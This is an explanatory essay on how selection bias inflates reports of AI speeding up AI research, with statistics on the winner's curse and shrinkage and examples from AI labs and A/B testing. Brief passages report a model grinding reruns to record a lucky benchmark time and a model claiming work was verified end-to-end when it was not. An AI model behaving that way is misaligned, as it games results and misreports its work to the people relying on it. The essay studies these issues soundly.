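# Correcting for selection bias in reports of AI accelerating research

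## How choosing impressive reports inflates an estimate

AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and sometimes propose ideas. Staff tell one another, and later the public, what the models achieved. Suppose staff at one company report that its newest model has made several major research contributions. How much faster is the company's research than it would be without the model?

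People report the AI contributions that looked impressive and leave out the rest, so an average of the reports describes an unusual group. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the rule that picked the visible cases is related to the quantity one wants to estimate. Here it usually makes the typical contribution look larger than it was. But it can also hide large contributions, and in those cases someone who always adjusts the estimate downward will end up with one that is too low.

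### What "faster" can mean

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the speed or output of research, compared with having no AI. An uplift figure means little unless the reader knows whose work and which output it covers. People use the word for at least three quantities, which can differ severalfold at the same company in the same month.

Time saved on a task is the easiest gain to observe. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, gives an example. A routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude, the company's model, found the cause in about two hours. The diagnosis would normally take two to three days, so Claude was roughly ten times faster, counting only working hours. But such emergencies fill only part of anyone's week. If they used to take up a twentieth of an engineer's time, handling them ten times faster frees 4.5% of the week, and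 the engineer's work overall goes about 5% faster.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, estimated a time saving of between 1.5x and 13x for seven of its own technical staff. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to do the work in 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The range covers only tasks on which people chose to use the agent, and people tend to choose it where it helps most.

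They also change what they do once a task takes less time. METR (2026) gives an example in a note on task substitution. An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still gives four hours to each kind of work, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value is between the two, at 41%, if value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests.

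The gap widens when AI sharply reduces the effort a task takes. METR's staff use the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it easy. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives examples from work there, such as building a tool that draws every dependency between the tasks in a project, or redoing a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. Anthropic's essay reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and that the engineer overseeing it estimated a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not otherwise have happened, so although they may well have been worth having, they did not save the company four years of planned work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, and the median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x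 and 2x for the value of the work, depending on the wording of the question.

Serial labor acceleration is the factor by which a whole staff would have to work faster, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes it as the factor at which the company would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which all its employees code, think, write and hold meetings that much faster but have no AI. Growing the staff by the same factor would be worth much less than speeding it up.

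Counts of output are a poor direct reading of this quantity. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic itself calls that figure almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. Under a standard economic model the serial acceleration is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same functionality, the answer drops to around 2. (Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.)

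The overall progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI help. It is even lower than the speedup in researchers' work, because researchers need computing power to test ideas and some progress comes simply from larger training runs. Redwood Research's best guess is that a staff working four times faster would make progress 1.75 times faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, and adds that overall progress probably won't keep pace with those measures.

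Forecasts depend heavily on these numbers. Redwood Research guessed that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, gave a serial acceleration of about 1.55x, and wrote that a true 4x would cut its median estimate of the time until a milestone called Automated Coder from four years to perhaps 1.3. Safety rules depend on these numbers too. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy has a threshold at AI-driven progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

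### Reported size, true size and error

Whichever quantity a report is about, one can write the reported size as the true size plus an error:

reported = true + error

The error is everything that separates the two, such as a rough guess at how long a person would have taken, a lucky benchmark run, or enthusiasm. We assume for now that errors average zero, so people understate as much as they overstate. The problem appears even under this generous assumption. Here are eight invented projects, with the working days AI saved on each.

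| Project | True saving | Error | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| B | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| C | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| D | 5 | +4 | 9 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 5 | +2 | 7 |
| G | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| H | 8 | −4 | 4 |

Across all the reports, the average reported saving is four days, which matches the average true saving. Now suppose that only the two highest reports, D and F, reach anyone outside the team. Their average reported saving is eight days, but their average true saving is five.

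This is the winner's curse. An estimate chosen because it is high tends to be too high. A report can reach the top because its true saving is large or because error raised its estimate, and for most top reports both are partly true. So the expected error is positive among the top reports, even though it is zero across all reports. Project H had the largest true saving, but error lowered its estimate, so it looks ordinary.

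The winner's curse grows with the size of the errors relative to the real differences between projects, and disappears if there are no errors. If the projects did not really differ, the ranking would reflect only error. In that case, with normally distributed errors, the highest of eight reports would exceed the truth by about 1.4 standard deviations of the error on average, and the highest of a hundred by about 2.5. A larger company with more projects will therefore hear best cases that are more exaggerated, even if its staff are just as honest.

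The system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, contains an almost pure example of selection inflating an estimate. A user had asked the model to make some code run faster. After finishing the optimization, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but logged a lucky 7.473 as "NEW BEST". The recorded improvement was 1.4%, although rerunning the code had not made it any faster.

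Research contributions can rarely be compared this cleanly, but METR's survey allows a small comparison. Seven respondents had put their gain in value at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public output for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gain. One of the others seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was better described as one in speed or volume than in value. Two checked cases are few, but both fit the model's prediction that the highest answers in a survey tend to be overestimates.

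### Four filters

In practice, a report has to get past several people before it leaves the company, and none of them selects reports by sorting a table and taking the top two rows.

People can only report an AI contribution if they notice it. Sudden help with a problem that has already taken two days is easy to notice, because the user has just experienced working without that help. Saving ten minutes forty times in a week is harder to notice, though it adds up to most of a working day. People also rarely keep track of the sessions they gave up on.

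Then the person tells colleagues, which favors a short story with a big ratio. The details left out are often the ones that would shrink the claim, such as the three earlier attempts or the colleague who suggested the method. The estimate also depends on who reports. About 2% of the people METR emailed answered its survey, and METR warns of significant selection bias for that reason. Among those who answered, heavier users of AI reported larger gains.

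Next the company may check the claim. Checking removes errors only from claims that somebody has made, and those are mostly flattering. When Anthropic followed up early claims of major contributions by Mythos Preview, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than or different from what was claimed, and it acknowledged that its "focus on positive claims provides some selection bias". A procedure like that would have caught the extra four days in project D but would not have been applied to project H, where a check would have raised the figure from four days to eight.

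Publication is the last stage of selection, and it favors results that outsiders can follow and that the company can safely reveal. OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) describes its case studies as "curated illustrations" and "not a systematic sample". OpenAI's November 2026 report, also titled *Research acceleration*, instead tracks agent usage, researchers' time, lines of code and experiments across the company's research work, so it does not depend on anyone having found a particular episode remarkable.

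A company also chooses what to publish based on the point it wants to make. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic argued that the model could not replace its researchers, and illustrated this with failures it had found by searching internal reports of problems. Anthropic believed these failures were representative, but a reader who saw only those pages would underestimate the model.

Modest preferences at each filter compound quickly. Suppose an impressive contribution has an 80% chance of passing each of the four filters, and an ordinary one has a 40% chance. About 41% of the impressive contributions then pass all four, compared with 2.6% of the ordinary ones. That is a ratio of 16 to 1, even though no one at any filter favored the better story by more than 2 to 1.

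### Size, attribution and denominator

The outsider who saw projects D and F concluded that the model saves eight days per project. Part of the mistake is that those two projects really saved only five days each. Measuring them again would fix this part. When projects can't be measured again, statisticians use shrinkage, which moves each estimate toward the average of its group and moves noisier estimates further.

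The five days may not all belong to the model, either. In one of OpenAI's case studies the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke were working on a decades-old problem of Paul Erdős and had got stuck on the final step. GPT‑5 contributed an idea that helped them complete the proof. Anyone who shortens this to "GPT‑5 solved an Erdős problem" has the size of the result right, and the attribution wrong. More careful measurement of the result will not help here. Someone has to go through the record and work out who supplied what. (The error can run the other way, when people forget how much of "their" idea came out of a session with the model.)

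The outsider also doesn't know the denominator, the total number of attempts that produced the reported successes. Without knowing about the other six projects, one of which saved no time, the outsider cannot correct the estimate from five days to the four that a typical project saved. In practice, the gap can be far wider than in this invented table, because two successes might have come from three attempts or from three hundred. Finding the missing number requires a count of the attempts or a random sample of ordinary projects.

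These are worth keeping separate, partly because a general discount will be wrong for most claims and partly because it's easy to discount twice. If a company has already investigated a claim, most of the error in the claimed size is gone, so applying the full discount will make the estimate too low.

### What stays hidden

Some filters, most clearly trade secrecy, make large contributions in particular less likely to be reported. An improvement that makes training much cheaper is worth more to a competitor than a story about debugging, so a company has good reason to publish the story and keep the improvement secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*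 (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measurements for companies to track and accepts that some may be too commercially sensitive to share beyond auditors or key officials.

A company can also publish a more modest conclusion than the one it holds in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor.

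Reports also leave out much of AI's help because people have become used to it. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and people don't tell their colleagues about every routine change. Yet Anthropic's essay argues that most progress in AI is incremental, with people scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If that is right, much of the uplift is in the routine work that people no longer mention.

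Reliance on AI can even keep the tasks it helps most out of a controlled study. METR (2026) found that developers in an experiment on AI and productivity were withholding tasks they would have hated to do without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Even so, the eight-day average is double the true average saving per project. The same two reports, from Projects D and F, also understate the total time the model saved the company, because they add up to sixteen days while all eight projects actually saved thirty-two.

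## Claude Mythos Preview's claimed research contributions

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. In the first weeks, some employees claimed that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and published the outcome on April 7, six weeks after staff got access.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports the outcome in one paragraph. Anthropic opens it by saying that early claims of large wins "have not held up", which is harsher than the sentences that follow. It found that each contribution was real, but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood".

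The paragraph is part of Anthropic's argument about a safety threshold. Mythos Preview had scored above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, but Anthropic argued that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. Much of its evidence concerned the older models that staff had used while building Mythos Preview. The early claims were among the few signs of what Mythos Preview itself might contribute to building the next model, so it mattered a good deal whether they held up.

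### Discovery and execution

Anthropic gives three explanations for the difference. In some cases the model seemed to have discovered something by itself, but inspection showed that it had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. In others, it became less clear who deserved credit once Anthropic considered the full timeline. Anthropic also says it becomes more confident about the size of a research contribution over time, so the change in its assessment was unsurprising.

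Only the remark about growing confidence concerns the size of a result. The human-specified approaches and the blurred timelines are errors of attribution, and correcting them can change who gets credit for a result without changing its size. Suppose a team reports that the model cut the cost of a training run by 10%. Repeating the comparison might show 6%, which corrects the size. The project's history might then show that a researcher proposed the method in January, a colleague ruled out two alternatives in February, and the model wrote the code and ran the experiments in March. The saving is still 6%, but the attribution share, the part of the contribution due to the AI and not to the people who directed it, is smaller.

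That share often has no single right value. If the team would have dropped the idea without the model, and the model would never have found it without the team, then the whole 6% depended on each of them, and giving both full credit counts it twice. If the researcher would have written the code herself but finished three weeks later, the model saved three weeks. An uplift estimate needs that figure because uplift is about speed. A claim that is wrong about independent discovery can still describe a real and possibly large speedup. Anthropic's paragraph is about independence and gives no figure for time saved.

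The remark about growing confidence also explains why Anthropic's estimates changed, but not why they fell. If early guesses are too low as often as they are too high, later knowledge should raise about half of them. Anthropic's caveat that it had focused on positive claims explains the fall.

### Checking only the positive claims

A rough calculation shows how large an effect that focus can have. Suppose true contributions vary between projects as much as staff err in judging them, and both follow a normal distribution. If a claim is above the average by two standard deviations of the true contributions, a check will lower it 92% of the time, even though staff understate as often as they overstate. Checks would lower all five such claims about two times in three. If Anthropic had instead picked five projects at random and checked staff's claims about them, the chance of all five being lowered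 would have been 1 in 32.

A run of downward revisions is roughly what honest staff would produce, so it is only weak evidence that they exaggerate. It is also only weak evidence that the model contributed little, because nobody checked the projects where people had claimed nothing. Six weeks is also a short time for research, and a contribution that took three months to produce results or to be recognized couldn't have been among the claims.

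Anthropic credits the advances it could identify behind Mythos Preview's jump in capability to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the older models had not helped significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it is least able to support in public, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. Such interviews can miss help from a model that people have forgotten. Anthropic describes checking the credit given to AI against a full timeline. The credit given to humans deserves the same scrutiny, but the interviews are the only check Anthropic describes for it.

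### The missing numbers

Readers can't use this story to calculate a discount for other impressive reports. They would need to divide each claim's size after checking by the size first claimed, then average the ratios, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of claims or the size of any of them before or after the check. It also doesn't give the names or roles of the people who judged them.

Anthropic's wording is consistent with any average ratio of checked to claimed savings between zero and one. It would fit equally well if five claims of a 10% saving each fell to 9% on checking, a ratio of 0.9, or if twenty such claims each fell to 1%, a ratio of 0.1. "Differently shaped" could even describe a contribution that turned out to matter more than its first description suggested, for some other purpose.

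Readers also need the number of claims to judge how far to trust an average, since one odd project among three would move it a lot. It matters who judged the claims, because a claim's author may defend it and a rival team may play it down. Anthropic writes only "some cases" and "others" without saying how many claims had attribution problems, so a reader can't tell which correction had the largest effect. Even a published ratio would apply only to claims from the first weeks of a new model, before staff had learned what to expect from it.

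Another result in Anthropic's card avoids most of these difficulties. An outside partner gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose creators already knew the five key insights. The model rediscovered four, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, found two. Judging from people's work on a simplified version, an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to think of, test and implement what Mythos Preview found. The creators had decided in advance what counted as a contribution, and nobody had to work out afterward which ideas came from the model. But the problem was unusually well suited to AI, with a clear signal of success and fast feedback, so four out of five is not the rate to expect in ordinary research. Time limits also held the model back, so the result is a lower bound on what it could do on this problem.

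### A record made by luck

The same card reports a timing record of 7.473 microseconds, against a stable median of about 7.58, and this case is small enough to check completely. The model set the record during about 160 extra runs, mostly of identical code, and its notes describe this method openly. It gave batches of runs names such as "grind" and "finalgrind", and one line of its reasoning reads "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low."

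How low should luck alone go? If N timings are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

expected fastest time = median − c(N) × σ

where c(N) is the expected largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution:

c(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

φ(x) is the standard normal density at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. The formula weights each value x by the chance that one draw lands there and all the others fall below it. A good approximation of the expected maximum is the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability (N − 0.375)/(N + 0.25). The expected maximum grows slowly with N, roughly like the square root of 2 ln N.

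Anthropic describes the record as an outlier of about two standard deviations. The record is 0.107 microseconds from the median, so one standard deviation is about 0.054 microseconds.

| Runs of identical code | c(N) | Expected fastest time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42 | 7.50 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 7.47 |
| 81 | 2.43 | 7.45 |
| 160 | 2.67 | 7.44 |

With 160 identical runs, luck alone should produce a best time of about 7.44, which is faster than the record. A single run beats the median by two standard deviations about once in 44 tries, so the chance of at least one such run in 160 is 97%. Anthropic says only that a majority of the runs used identical code. Even if only 81 did, the chance is still 84%, and 27 runs would have been enough to expect a record of this size. Luck therefore accounts for all of the apparent 0.6% improvement from the model's earlier best of 7.521 to 7.473.

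Real timings aren't quite normally distributed. Other processes on a machine often slow a program down and rarely speed it up, so very fast runs tend to be scarcer than the formula assumes. This may be why the record fell a little short of the prediction. Programmers often report the fastest of several runs to reduce the effect of these slowdowns. Comparing the fastest runs is fair if both versions of the code get the same number of runs, but here the later record had many more chances than the earlier one.

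The correction is possible because the number of runs, their spread and the typical result are all reported. Anthropic published none of these for the staff's claims.

Rechecking can also push figures up. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described a fault in a test that asks a model to make a small language model train faster. The score depended partly on which processor a run was given. Anthropic held the processor constant and repeated the test for all its recent models, with about 30 trials each. Seven of the eight earlier scores rose, and the other fell by 0.5%. The score for Claude Opus 4.7 went from about 35x to 51x. The fault had nothing to do with selection, so the size of the correction can't be applied to staff claims. But Anthropic measured the correction by repeating the test on all these models, including those with low scores.

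### From claims to samples

Anthropic's discussion of AI research in that June card doesn't follow up on individual claims. Anthropic sampled 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 and had Claude search the transcripts for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 41 transcripts, or 4.6%, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16, it had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. After changing a revenue report, for example, it told the user it had verified the change "end-to-end", but its checks hadn't executed the report, which failed as soon as the user tried it.

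Such mistakes are one source of inflated claims, since people who report a contribution often start from the model's own summary of what it did. These figures, unlike those in the April follow-up, come with a denominator.

Anthropic also looked for typical sessions by having an automated grader score each transcript for the value of the work, and it described examples near the median. In one, a researcher wanted to steer a model in a new direction, and Claude read the existing code, built the tools, ran the experiment and reported graded results. In another, an engineer asked for a set of safety test prompts in six languages. Claude produced them, but it also overwrote another session's change and presented its code as verified, although the run it cited came before its last edits. In both sessions a person set the task and Claude carried it out, which resembles what Anthropic found behind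 some of the April claims.

Examples near the median correct for the habit of reporting only the best cases, but they can understate the total contribution if a few sessions produce most of the value. A company therefore needs both the random sample and the follow-up of big claims.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gave less specific evidence than before. Anthropic again examined cases where the model fell short of skilled researchers, but did not quote any of them or follow up individual claims. It reported that the model still exaggerated how complete its work was, and that its weaknesses were smaller than those of some earlier models.

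### How the judgment moved

In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, as it had concluded about Opus 4.6 in February, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the February judgment was based mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The April judgment was made by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the company's safety policy and who relied on conversations with employees and on watching how research progressed.

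In June, Anthropic described AI's help as "well short" of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and said the gains were more in engineering than in research judgment. In July, it placed Claude Opus 5 below the threshold as well, with research abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because of what it called "early signs of potential acceleration". In the September card, Anthropic reached the same conclusion but added that its indicators lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent speedup.

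The disagreement became open in November, with Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) tested the model and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of these tests before METR signed off on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted most of Anthropic's risk judgments but objected to the company again placing its model below the threshold, days after METR published an estimate that Anthropic's research had sped up by about a factor of two.

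### Good practice and self-interest

There is a strong case that Anthropic handled the April claims well. It checked each one and said that all the contributions were real, when it could have dismissed them. It explained how the misunderstandings arose and volunteered a caveat that weakens its own argument. METR's later opinion is also consistent with a downward correction. In a statement that Anthropic printed in September, METR said it suspected that staff had overestimated the productivity gain from Mythos Preview when they put it at around 4x.

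The less charitable reading is that Anthropic had an incentive to conclude that the model was below the threshold. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to argue that its safeguards were good enough, which is harder than arguing that it needn't worry yet. Anthropic ran the follow-up, focused it on positive claims, kept the details private, and then used the result as one of four reasons for its conclusion. Checking only positive claims will mostly move the evidence toward "below the threshold", even if the people doing the checking are honest.

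Anthropic has the opposite interest when it sells the model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) begins with a list of successes, including two open problems in the physics of black holes and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The list doesn't include the number of attempts. Anthropic's interests in looking safe and looking capable don't cancel out, because they affect different documents for different readers.

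None of this shows that the April verdict was wrong, because the signs of faster research came later and mostly concern later models. The follow-up is good evidence for the narrower claim that people who see a new model finish a hard piece of research can mistake execution for discovery.

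## Winning product experiments at Airbnb and Bing

Internet companies have long faced a similar problem, and they keep records of their failures as well as their successes. Before a company such as Airbnb or Microsoft changes its website for everyone, it runs an A/B test, in which it shows the change to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. The company launches the changes that do well, and at the end of the year it may add up their measured gains to see what each team achieved. An AI laboratory makes a similar calculation when it totals the research gains it credits to its models.

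Successful product experiments usually produce small gains. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Power Analysis is Essential* that 250 experiments on Airbnb's search results raised the site's conversion rate by 6% in total over a year and a half, and that the average successful experiment raised it by 0.3%. That implies about 20 successes in 250 attempts. Effects this small are hard to tell from noise, so the winner's curse can be strong.

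### The error in the total

Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied how far the summed gains of launched changes overstate the truth. Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, follows their ideas in a derivation for Amazon's experiments. Call the true gain θ, the measured gain x and the cutoff for launching c. The standard error, s, is the typical size of the chance error in a measurement. If measurements are normally distributed around the true gain, then a change that passes the cutoff has an average measured gain of

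θ + s × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (c − θ) / s

As before, φ is the standard normal density, and 1 − Φ(z) is the chance of passing. The second term is the overstatement, which is always positive. Multiplying it by the chance of passing gives s × φ(z), the average amount each test adds to the error in the total.

Suppose a laboratory tests changes its AI has proposed to make training cheaper. Each measurement has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the laboratory adopts any change with a measured saving above 8%.

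| True saving | Chance of adoption | Average measured saving if adopted | Overstatement if adopted (points) | Average error added to the total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 9.8% | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| 8% | 50% | 11.2% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 14% | 93% | 14.6% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A change that truly saves 2% rarely passes, but when it does, the laboratory records almost five times the real saving. Changes near the cutoff add the most error to the total, because they pass often and usually partly by luck.

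Nobody knows the true gains, so Lee and Shen use estimates instead. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a plug-in estimate, with repeated resampling of the data to find its uncertainty. Plugging in noisy measurements can work well. If true savings average 2% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the real error in the laboratory's total is 0.62 points per change tested, and using measured savings in the formula gives 0.64. But this sum includes every test, so the laboratory also needs the measurements for the changes it dropped.

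*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that the bias persists even with infinitely many experiments, as long as each has a limited number of users. Chance errors normally cancel when many results are added together, but they don't here because the company has kept mostly the results with favorable errors.

A company can check the total by withholding all the changes from a group of users, called a holdout. Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout* describes this practice at Facebook. Most product teams on the main app set aside 1–5% of users at the start of each half-year. At the end, they compare these users with everyone else to measure the combined effect of everything the team launched. The comparison is a new measurement, so the luck that got a change launched does not carry over into it. It also accounts for changes that interfere with one another, though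 it can't show how much each change contributed to the gain.

A laboratory could do something similar by training one model with its methods from six months ago and another with every change adopted since. Comparing the two would check the summed savings, but it would not show how much faster the research went or how much of the saving was due to AI.

Kessler estimated how much selection bias inflated the total gain from Amazon's 2023 A/B tests. After a correction that assumed every test followed the same launch rule, the total was 41% of the raw one. This estimate comes from a statistical model, not a holdout comparison, so it depends on the model's assumptions. The correction also differed greatly between product groups. One group kept 58% of its raw total and another only 20%, so applying the overall discount to both would have understated the first group's total and overstated the second's.

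### Shrinking a single claim

The correction Kessler used is shrinkage. Its simplest version assumes that true gains vary normally around their group's average, and that each measurement varies normally around its true gain. The best estimate of the true gain is then

posterior mean = m + [t² / (t² + s²)] × (x − m)

The posterior mean is the average true gain among cases that would have produced the same measurement. The group's true gains have mean m and standard deviation t, x is the claimed gain, and s is its standard error. The fraction in square brackets is the share of the gap between the claim and the group average that remains after the correction. It is close to 1 when the measurement is precise and close to 0 when the noise is much larger than the real differences between projects.

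Suppose a team claims a saving of x = 15%, and the laboratory's numbers are m = 2%, t = 3% and s = 4%. The fraction is 9 / (9 + 16), or 0.36. The claim is 13 points above the average, and 36% of 13 is about 4.7, so the estimate is about 2 + 4.7 = 6.7%. The remaining standard deviation is 2.4 points, which gives a 95% range from about 2% to 11%.

The estimate for the same 15% claim depends on the measurement's standard error. It would be 13.7% with a standard error of 1 point and 2.8% with a standard error of 12 points. A reader who knows only the 15% can't tell which estimate to use.

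Shrinkage also corrects the total. In this example, about 12 in 100 changes pass the 8% cutoff. Their measured savings average 10.4%, but their true savings average 5.0%. Applying the formula to each adopted change also gives an average of 5.0%, so it removes all the bias the cutoff created, even though the formula has no term for the cutoff.

### Tweedie's formula

The shrinkage formula needs a prior, meaning a distribution of true gains that the analyst assumes before looking at the claim. Tweedie's formula avoids stating one. The statistician Herbert Robbins reported it in 1956, and Bradley Efron examined its merits and limits in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). If p(x) is the density of all the measured gains, then

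posterior mean = x + s² × (slope of log p at x)

In the laboratory's example, claims near 14% are about 2.8 times as common as claims near 16%, so a claim of 15% is more likely to come from a smaller saving with good luck than from a larger one with bad luck. The slope of log p at 15% is −0.52. Multiplying it by s², which is 16, gives −8.3, and adding that to 15% again gives an estimate of 6.7%. The analyst found this estimate from the distribution of claims, without knowing m or t.

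In practice the analyst has to estimate that slope. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, describe fitting a smooth curve to the results of many past experiments that share the same standard error. Geneticists also use this method, and *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* explains how they correct the largest measured effects using the whole set of effects measured across the genome. Because few claims are very large, the curve is least certain for the largest claims, where the correction matters most.

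Missing claims can also distort the slope, depending on how the chance of publication varies with the size of the claim. If the laboratory publishes every claim above 8% and none below, the slope at 15% and the estimate stay the same. If larger claims are steadily more likely to be published, the curve falls too gently and the formula shrinks the claim too little. For example, if the chance of publication doubles with every extra 5 percentage points, the estimate for the 15% claim is 8.9% instead of 6.7%. If trade secrecy instead halves the chance with every extra 5 points, the estimate is 4.5%, which is too low.

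### Does a correct prior already handle selection?

The shrinkage formula gives the same answer whether a claim was picked at random or because it was the best of the year, which many people find odd. The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this in 1994. Bayesian statisticians update a prior with everything they observed, so learning that someone chose a result because it was large doesn't change their conclusion. Classical statisticians judge a procedure by how it would perform over many repetitions, so they do need to correct for the choice.

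*A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn 2008) illustrates Dawid's point by simulating ten drug treatments at a time. In 500 runs Senn picked one of the ten at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest measured effect. The noise was large enough that a treatment's true effect was expected to be only 20% as far from the average as its measured effect. In the simulation, the figure was 19% for the random picks and 20% for the winners. The winners had higher measurements, but at any given measurement the true effects were about the same in both groups.

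Senn (2013) explains why in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*. Anyone who states a normal prior with a known average and spread is claiming as much knowledge as thousands of very large past experiments would provide. The other nine treatments add almost nothing to that.

Dawid's argument follows from its assumptions, but it requires a prior that analysts seldom have. It also assumes that each measurement concerns a different project. Senn gives the example of someone who takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them at random into ten batches and reports the best batch. A Bayesian must account for that choice. Similarly, Mudd and colleagues see no need for an adjustment when a company tests many different changes and launches the winners, but they do when it tests one change repeatedly and counts only the successful tests. Mythos Preview's timing record came mostly from reruns of identical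 code, so it needs the correction for the best of many draws.

The other projects also matter when the analyst is unsure of the group's average. Senn gives an example in which the best drug in a class has a measured effect of 3, the others average 1, and the average over all classes is 0. Shrinkage that ignores the other drugs gives an estimate of 2. If drugs in the same class are really all alike and there are 100 of them, the estimate falls to about 1. If most of the variation is within classes, the estimate rises slightly above 2, because the other drugs' average is evidence that this class is better than usual. For an AI laboratory, a class might be all the projects that used one model. An impressive result from a model that did little elsewhere should be shrunk more than the same result from a model that helped nearly everywhere, unless projects with the same model vary a lot.

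*Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse"* responds to a reader's question about Airbnb's correction by recommending a multilevel model, which estimates the groups and their members together. The model still needs data from the members that did badly.

The worst prior for this purpose is one built from winners. Suppose an analyst sees only the laboratory's adopted changes, whose measured savings average 10.4%, and uses that average as m. These savings have a standard deviation of just 2.1 points because the cutoff removed everything below 8%. Noise alone should produce a standard deviation of 4 points, so the analyst concludes that the changes don't really differ and sets t to zero. The formula then moves every claim to the inflated average of 10.4%. The 15% claim should have dropped to 6.7%, and a claim of 8.1% rises when it should have dropped to 4.2%. When only winners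 are available, the analyst needs a selection model, which also estimates how likely each kind of result is to appear.

Dawid himself commented, in response to Senn's article, that choosing what to estimate after seeing the data can make the answer far more sensitive to the prior. The formula that Mudd and colleagues developed at Meta shows how much the prior can matter. It shrinks claims toward zero, but weakens the shrinkage for large claims. With the laboratory's t and s, it reduces the 15% claim to 11.8%, while ordinary shrinkage toward zero reduces it to 5.4%.

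### Fat tails at Bing

A normal prior makes very large true gains almost impossible. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, tested that assumption on about 1,505 experiments at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They found that the true effects had very fat tails, meaning that extreme values were far more common than a normal distribution allows. They fitted a Student's t-distribution, whose tails get fatter as its degrees of freedom decrease, and estimated between 1 and 2 degrees of freedom. In that range the variance is infinite, so the variance measured in a sample doesn't settle on a fixed value as more results are added.

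Far out in a fat tail, Tweedie's formula makes smaller corrections to larger claims. The density of results there falls as a power of the claimed effect x, and the slope of its logarithm is about −(ν + 1) / x, where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. The formula multiplies this slope by the squared standard error, s², so it shrinks the claim by about (ν + 1)s² / x. With a normal prior, the correction grows in proportion to the claim's distance from the average.

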